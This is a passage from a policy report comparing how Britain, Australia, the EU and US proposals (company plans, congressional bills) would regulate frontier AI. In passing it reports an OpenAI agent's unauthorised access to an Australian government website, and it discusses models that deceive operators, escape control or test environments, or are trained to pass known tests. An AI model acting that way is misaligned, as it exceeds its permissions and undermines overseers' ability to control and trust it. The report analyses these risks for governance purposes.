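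AISI and the NCSC lend each other experts, which has given Britain good tests, but neither has the legal power to order an AI company to do anything.

In October 2026 the government announced measures to deal with this and other weaknesses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilot projects in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The government will now extend these pilots. AISI and the NCSC will work out how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers will also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

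The legal changes would come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers will explore whether the bill and related rules should also cover AI systems that escape human control. Using a bill already before Parliament is quicker than writing a new one. However, a law about essential services gives regulators power mainly over the organisations that an AI model might damage, and may do little to control the model's developer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked developers, without ordering them, not to release systems they can't adequately control.

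The measures also suggest that civilian bodies, as well as security agencies, can narrow AI oversight to hacking. AISI is a civilian body that tests for several dangers, and the Cabinet Office led the announcement, yet most of the new work concerns networks and AI agents. Recent incidents had involved hacking, and politicians tend to respond to what has just happened.

British testing also depends on decisions made in the United States. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, though the framework may not have been the reason. The Cabinet Office says AISI's latest evaluations followed work with both developers and the US government, which suggests that a developer's consent is no longer always enough for AISI to test a model.

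### Australia's planned regulator

On November 10, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website that provides health insurance statistics. OpenAI told the government only in September and later apologised. It isn't clear that the breach broke any Australian law, which helps explain why ministers wanted a new law.

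The regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, keep their models secure throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government about incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, outside organisations would also have to evaluate the models. Companies that broke the rules would face fines, but the government has yet to decide the amount. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027.

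Australia responded to a hacking incident with a regulator for AI companies, whereas the United States had earlier responded to hacking abilities by giving its security agencies a larger role. The kind of danger therefore doesn't determine by itself where AI oversight belongs.

Australia seems not to have decided where the regulator will sit. Mills describes it as a dedicated body, and ABC News names no department or existing agency that would house it. Australia already has an AI Safety Institute in its industry department. Placing the regulator there would keep it close to the institute's testers, but also inside a department that promotes business. A better precedent may be the eSafety Commissioner, which Australia created in 2015 to protect children online. The commissioner makes independent decisions but relies on the larger communications regulator for staff and support. The office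 also shows that a legislature can keep adding duties to an agency founded for a single mission. Since December 2025, it has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

### What such young authorities can show

Most of these arrangements are too new to judge by their results. The ACN has had its AI powers for six weeks, the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for four months, and Australia's regulator doesn't exist yet.

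Mission dilution should become visible much sooner, because it starts with staff and money. If the ACN still has only a handful of AI inspectors in 2028 while its cybersecurity staff has grown, the problem will be clear before any accident. The same figures would show whether Germany's network regulator treats AI as a real duty. The current totals of 669 and 3,000 staff don't show how many people work on AI, so the Commission should ask every national authority to report its AI staff and spending separately.

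The AI Act also allows an unusually good comparison of different kinds of regulator. The EU's 27 countries must enforce the same rules on roughly the same timetable, but they have chosen different kinds of agency to do it. By about 2030, researchers could compare how many AI products each authority inspected, how many serious faults it found and how quickly it acted. They would have to account for richer countries tending to have better regulators, as Čihák and Podpiera did for finance. Inspection counts could also mislead, because an authority can raise its count by choosing easy inspections.

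Even a clear result would apply mainly to AI products. An agency that is good at checking recruitment software in many small companies might be bad at deciding, within days, whether one powerful model is safe to release. Among the governments in the table, only the EU and China now have national or EU-level regulators with standing legal powers over frontier developers, and neither has put frontier AI under the same regulator as biotechnology or neurotechnology.

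## What legislators, companies and researchers propose

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, so American plans matter most. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one professor who expects the Trump administration to veto anything Democrats pass, and another who thinks Republicans may be willing to work with them on a safety law.

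None of the main American plans of 2026 would make one regulator responsible for frontier AI and also for gene synthesis companies, brain implants or the security of hospital networks. These plans show which options have serious backers, but not which kind of regulator works.

### Agencies for several technologies

Some older plans were much broader. In 2009 J. Clarence Davies, who had helped design the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote a report on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. He proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would absorb six existing agencies, including the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. He wanted it to be mainly a scientific body that also regulated, so that it could study new technologies before deciding how to control them.

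His plan suited nanotechnology better than it would suit AI. The same toxicologist can study how a tiny particle in sunscreen affects the factory worker who mixes it, the customer who buys it and the river it washes into. Few specialists could study both a frontier model and a brain implant as easily. Congress never created the department, so we don't know whether its scientists would have kept up with new technologies.

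In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. He had noticed that different agencies handled different kinds of robots, with aviation officials responsible for drones and medical officials for surgical robots, and that none of them built up much general expertise. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars were accelerating by themselves, the Transportation Department had to borrow NASA engineers to look for an electronic fault. Calo's commission would have advised other agencies and, at least initially, made no rules. It would have pooled expertise while leaving existing agencies' powers in place, and today's AI testing institutes have a similar role.

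Other plans would put AI under the same regulator as the rest of the digital economy. Senator Michael Bennet proposed a commission for digital platforms in 2022 and extended the bill to some AI services a year later. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission that would have licensed the largest platforms and enforced competition and privacy rules. Congress passed neither bill.

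The argument for a digital regulator is that some companies hold the data, the computing power and the models. A privacy rule can limit what a company trains its model on, and a merger can determine who can afford the training. But people notice a privacy breach or a price rise much sooner than a poorly tested model, so a digital regulator would be at high risk of mission dilution, much like the Financial Services Authority. Knowing how to analyse a merger also doesn't help an official test whether a model can hack.

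### The senators' four options

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published what the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls the first congressional framework devoted to AI's extreme risks. They wanted public comments before writing a bill, so they left open who would do the overseeing. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a copy of the text, gives four options:

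- a coordinating body, modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies
- the Commerce Department, which has NIST and the bureau that controls exports
- the Energy Department, which has powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience of keeping secrets
- a new agency, because frontier AI's risks don't fit neatly into any existing one

The senators said that whichever option Congress chose, including a new agency, the body would need AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, who could come on loan from other agencies.

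A developer would have needed a licence to release a frontier model, and the model would have been evaluated only for those four dangers. A model that deceived its developers or escaped their control could have passed. The framework also covered models built for bioengineering, but only if their training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than developers of biological models typically use. In December 2024 the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would have given the oversight role to an office inside the Commerce Department.

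Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department. Their 2025 bill would have put a mandatory testing programme there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories have unusually good nuclear and computing expertise. But the department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of developing nuclear power, and researchers at its laboratories want advanced AI for their own work, so overseeing AI could conflict with its other missions.

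### What the AI companies want

The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published plans for oversight in the summer of 2026, when the government was already intervening without clear rules. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic temporarily disabled two models because of export controls and that OpenAI changed a model at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. A predictable process is easier to plan around than sudden orders, so both had a commercial reason to want a regulator.

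In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the most powerful AI models pass safety tests before release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for airliners, which must pass such tests before carrying passengers. Testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release only if it posed at least one of these dangers.

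The same plan treats DNA screening separately. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, lists gene synthesis screening among measures to make society more resilient, along with stronger software for essential services. It doesn't suggest that the AI regulator should run either measure.

Amodei's essay also contains an argument against having one regulator for AI and biotechnology, although he doesn't present it as one. He wants tougher rules for AI models but faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover, because he thinks drug regulators will struggle to handle the number of new medicines. The head of an agency that did both jobs would have to tell some staff to be more cautious and others to work faster. Separate bureaus within the agency could probably manage that, but a fully merged staff might not.

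By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a pause but thinks companies must slow down enough to develop AI safely. Stanton sets out Amodei's five principles. First, companies would assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or start using it internally. Second, government agencies or government-licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release. Third, evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Fourth, a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Fifth, the law would moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

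The last two tasks require people who understand how companies train models and can tell how much of the research AI is doing. A virologist would have little to contribute to them. As an AI regulator takes on more duties like these, a smaller share of its work overlaps with biology or network security.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly pay for. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

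The AI watchdog that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposes would test models for hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It would regulate only AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped to have it working by the end of the year.

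Claims Journal reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulating organisation and supervise it, which would explain the choice. But the SEC's staff know about fraud and financial disclosure, so they would have trouble telling whether the body they supervised was testing models well.

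OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving CAISI permanent legal status, more money and the ability to hire quickly at competitive pay. Security and scientific agencies would immediately lend it staff and data. The centre would test the most capable models for hacking, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It would also track how far AI is speeding up its own development. Biodefence and network security would stay with other agencies.

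Testing would become mandatory before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed centre would miss deadlines, and the companies would benefit. OpenAI asks for the funding that would prevent this, but Congress could adopt the deadline without providing the money.

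Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that all three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Company support for regulation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The weaknesses in each company's plan may be more informative. OpenAI's evaluator can't stop a release, and Hassabis's tests begin as voluntary. Amodei's plan has the strongest powers of the three, but a company that already runs a large safety programme would find its rules easier to follow than some of its rivals would.

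### The plans in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what Congress allowed its predecessor in 2024. CAISI would license private organisations to check the largest developers. The draft also covers cybersecurity and jobs, but it gives that work to other agencies instead of creating one regulator for every field. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the cybersecurity agency CISA would consult CAISI and then award grants for securing widely used open-source software, and the Labor Department would study AI's effects on employment.

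In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the AI part into the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists protecting people from catastrophe and sparing companies a patchwork of state rules among their aims. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge.

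The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An AI model would also have to contribute by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

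Private verifiers would do most of the checking. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, but each developer would choose its own verifier, so the earlier worry about companies shopping for the friendliest regulator applies here.

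Another weakness of the bill is that it covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, the law would not cover it. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, released a framework in October. Earlier in the year she co-sponsored a bill, described in the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), under which CAISI would promote voluntary standards and set up test facilities with the national laboratories. The new framework goes much further. NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, according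 to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell's staff have not decided how to enforce the standards. The framework would also direct the government to help states and cities protect essential services from AI-powered attacks, which is assistance rather than regulation.

The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have government officials themselves test models and inspect each company's safety practices from the outset. Officials could also step in when the written standards did not yet cover an immediate threat, subject to quick court review. The proposal resembles the strong supervision that some legal scholars favour, and it would need many more skilled officials than the FRONTIER Act would.

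The main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who would test | Main dangers | Could the government stop a release? | Would it regulate anything besides AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King, 2024 | A federal body with experts on loan | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons | Yes, by refusing a licence | Large sellers of computing power would report big purchases |
| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | A government agency or authorised private testers | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Yes | No |
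| Hassabis, 2026 | An industry-funded body, with federal help | Hacking, biological threats, deception | Not at first; later a model would have to pass | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | CAISI, with lent staff and data | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Possibly, by emergency order | No |
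| Cantwell, 2026 | Government and outside testers | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, loss of control and escape from test environments | Not decided | No |

The proposals have changed most since 2024 in the dangers they cover. The senators' framework was about people misusing AI to build weapons. All the 2026 plans in the table also cover models that deceive people or escape human control, a problem biosecurity and nuclear agencies have never had to deal with.

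### Testing for weapons and testing for deception

One of Cantwell's aides, speaking anonymously to Roll Call, suggested dividing the testing by type of danger. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside group might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

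This division is sensible for two reasons. Government scientists know details about weapons that no private tester should have, so they can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others. Research on deception developed largely in AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and much of it is public. But the division won't always hold, because questions about a model's behaviour can arise during a hacking exercise, as they did in the British test that AISI described in October.

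Cantwell made a related argument at a 2026 hearing, saying that the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security should lead the testing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University agreed that the government already employs the biologists and nuclear experts. He added that each threat has "its own supply chain and ecosystem." His first point supports pooling expertise, but his second suggests that different agencies should handle the remedies.

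The FRONTIER Act also brings in specialists without transferring any agency's powers. The Under Secretary could form an expert panel on a particular danger to advise on which verifiers should be licensed, and a verifier could hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the result. A small firm with expertise in pathogens could therefore do the biological part of the assessments for several verifiers, though a gap in its expertise would then affect them all.

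### Objections to an AI regulator

Some people think the existing regulators are enough. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* advised Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports that advice in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. It wants regulators with expertise in each field to oversee AI in that field, and industry to lead on standards.

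This argument is strong for AI products, since the FDA knows much more about a diagnostic program than a new AI agency would. It is much weaker for frontier models, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one field, and no American regulator has a standing legal duty to check it before release. DNA screening had the same problem for nearly two decades. The administration seems to have recognized this problem, since by July it was considering a new regulator of its own. Axios reports that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach would no longer work.

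Another objection is that no single regulator should have final authority. Dean Ball's plan for competing private certifiers, described earlier, reflects this view. OpenAI also rejects a "single institutional gatekeeper", and Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Several testers can catch one another's mistakes. But the Institute for Security and Technology says that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing. So few companies may not provide enough business for many good verifiers.

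People disagree most about the role of defence and intelligence agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations article about a FINRA-style regulator warns that the body could turn into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies without their legal protections. One of its three writers, Vinh Nguyen, was the NSA's chief AI officer, so the warning comes partly from an insider. The article also says that allies may be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards, and argues that the public won't trust a regulator that measures only what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality.

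However, the same article warns that a purely civilian tester might leave a dangerous ability unexamined, and the United States could then learn about it from an enemy. The plans that let a civilian body borrow security specialists are meant to avoid both problems. Amodei's request for a defined procedure instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" addresses part of the first, because companies and courts could then see why the government had blocked a model.

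The concern about jobs and privacy could push a regulator towards the broad digital commission that Warren and Graham wanted. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* instead proposes that the federal government concentrate on cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control, and leave the states free to make laws about everything else. The AI regulator would then have a narrow job and states could still address AI's other effects, but companies would face different rules in different states.

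### What the public has said

Surveys have asked people whom they trust with AI, but the most relevant ones are fairly old. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military and in university researchers to develop AI. Only 26% had that much confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. The public may therefore be more comfortable with a security agency than many researchers are, though people who trust the military to develop AI may not want it to regulate AI.

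A 2023 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked more than 4,000 adults who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely. An independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41%. This is modest support for a regulator independent of ministers and companies. Neither the SEC plan nor a Commerce Department office would fully provide that independence. Both surveys predate today's models, and neither asked whether the regulator should also oversee biotechnology, neurotechnology or cybersecurity.
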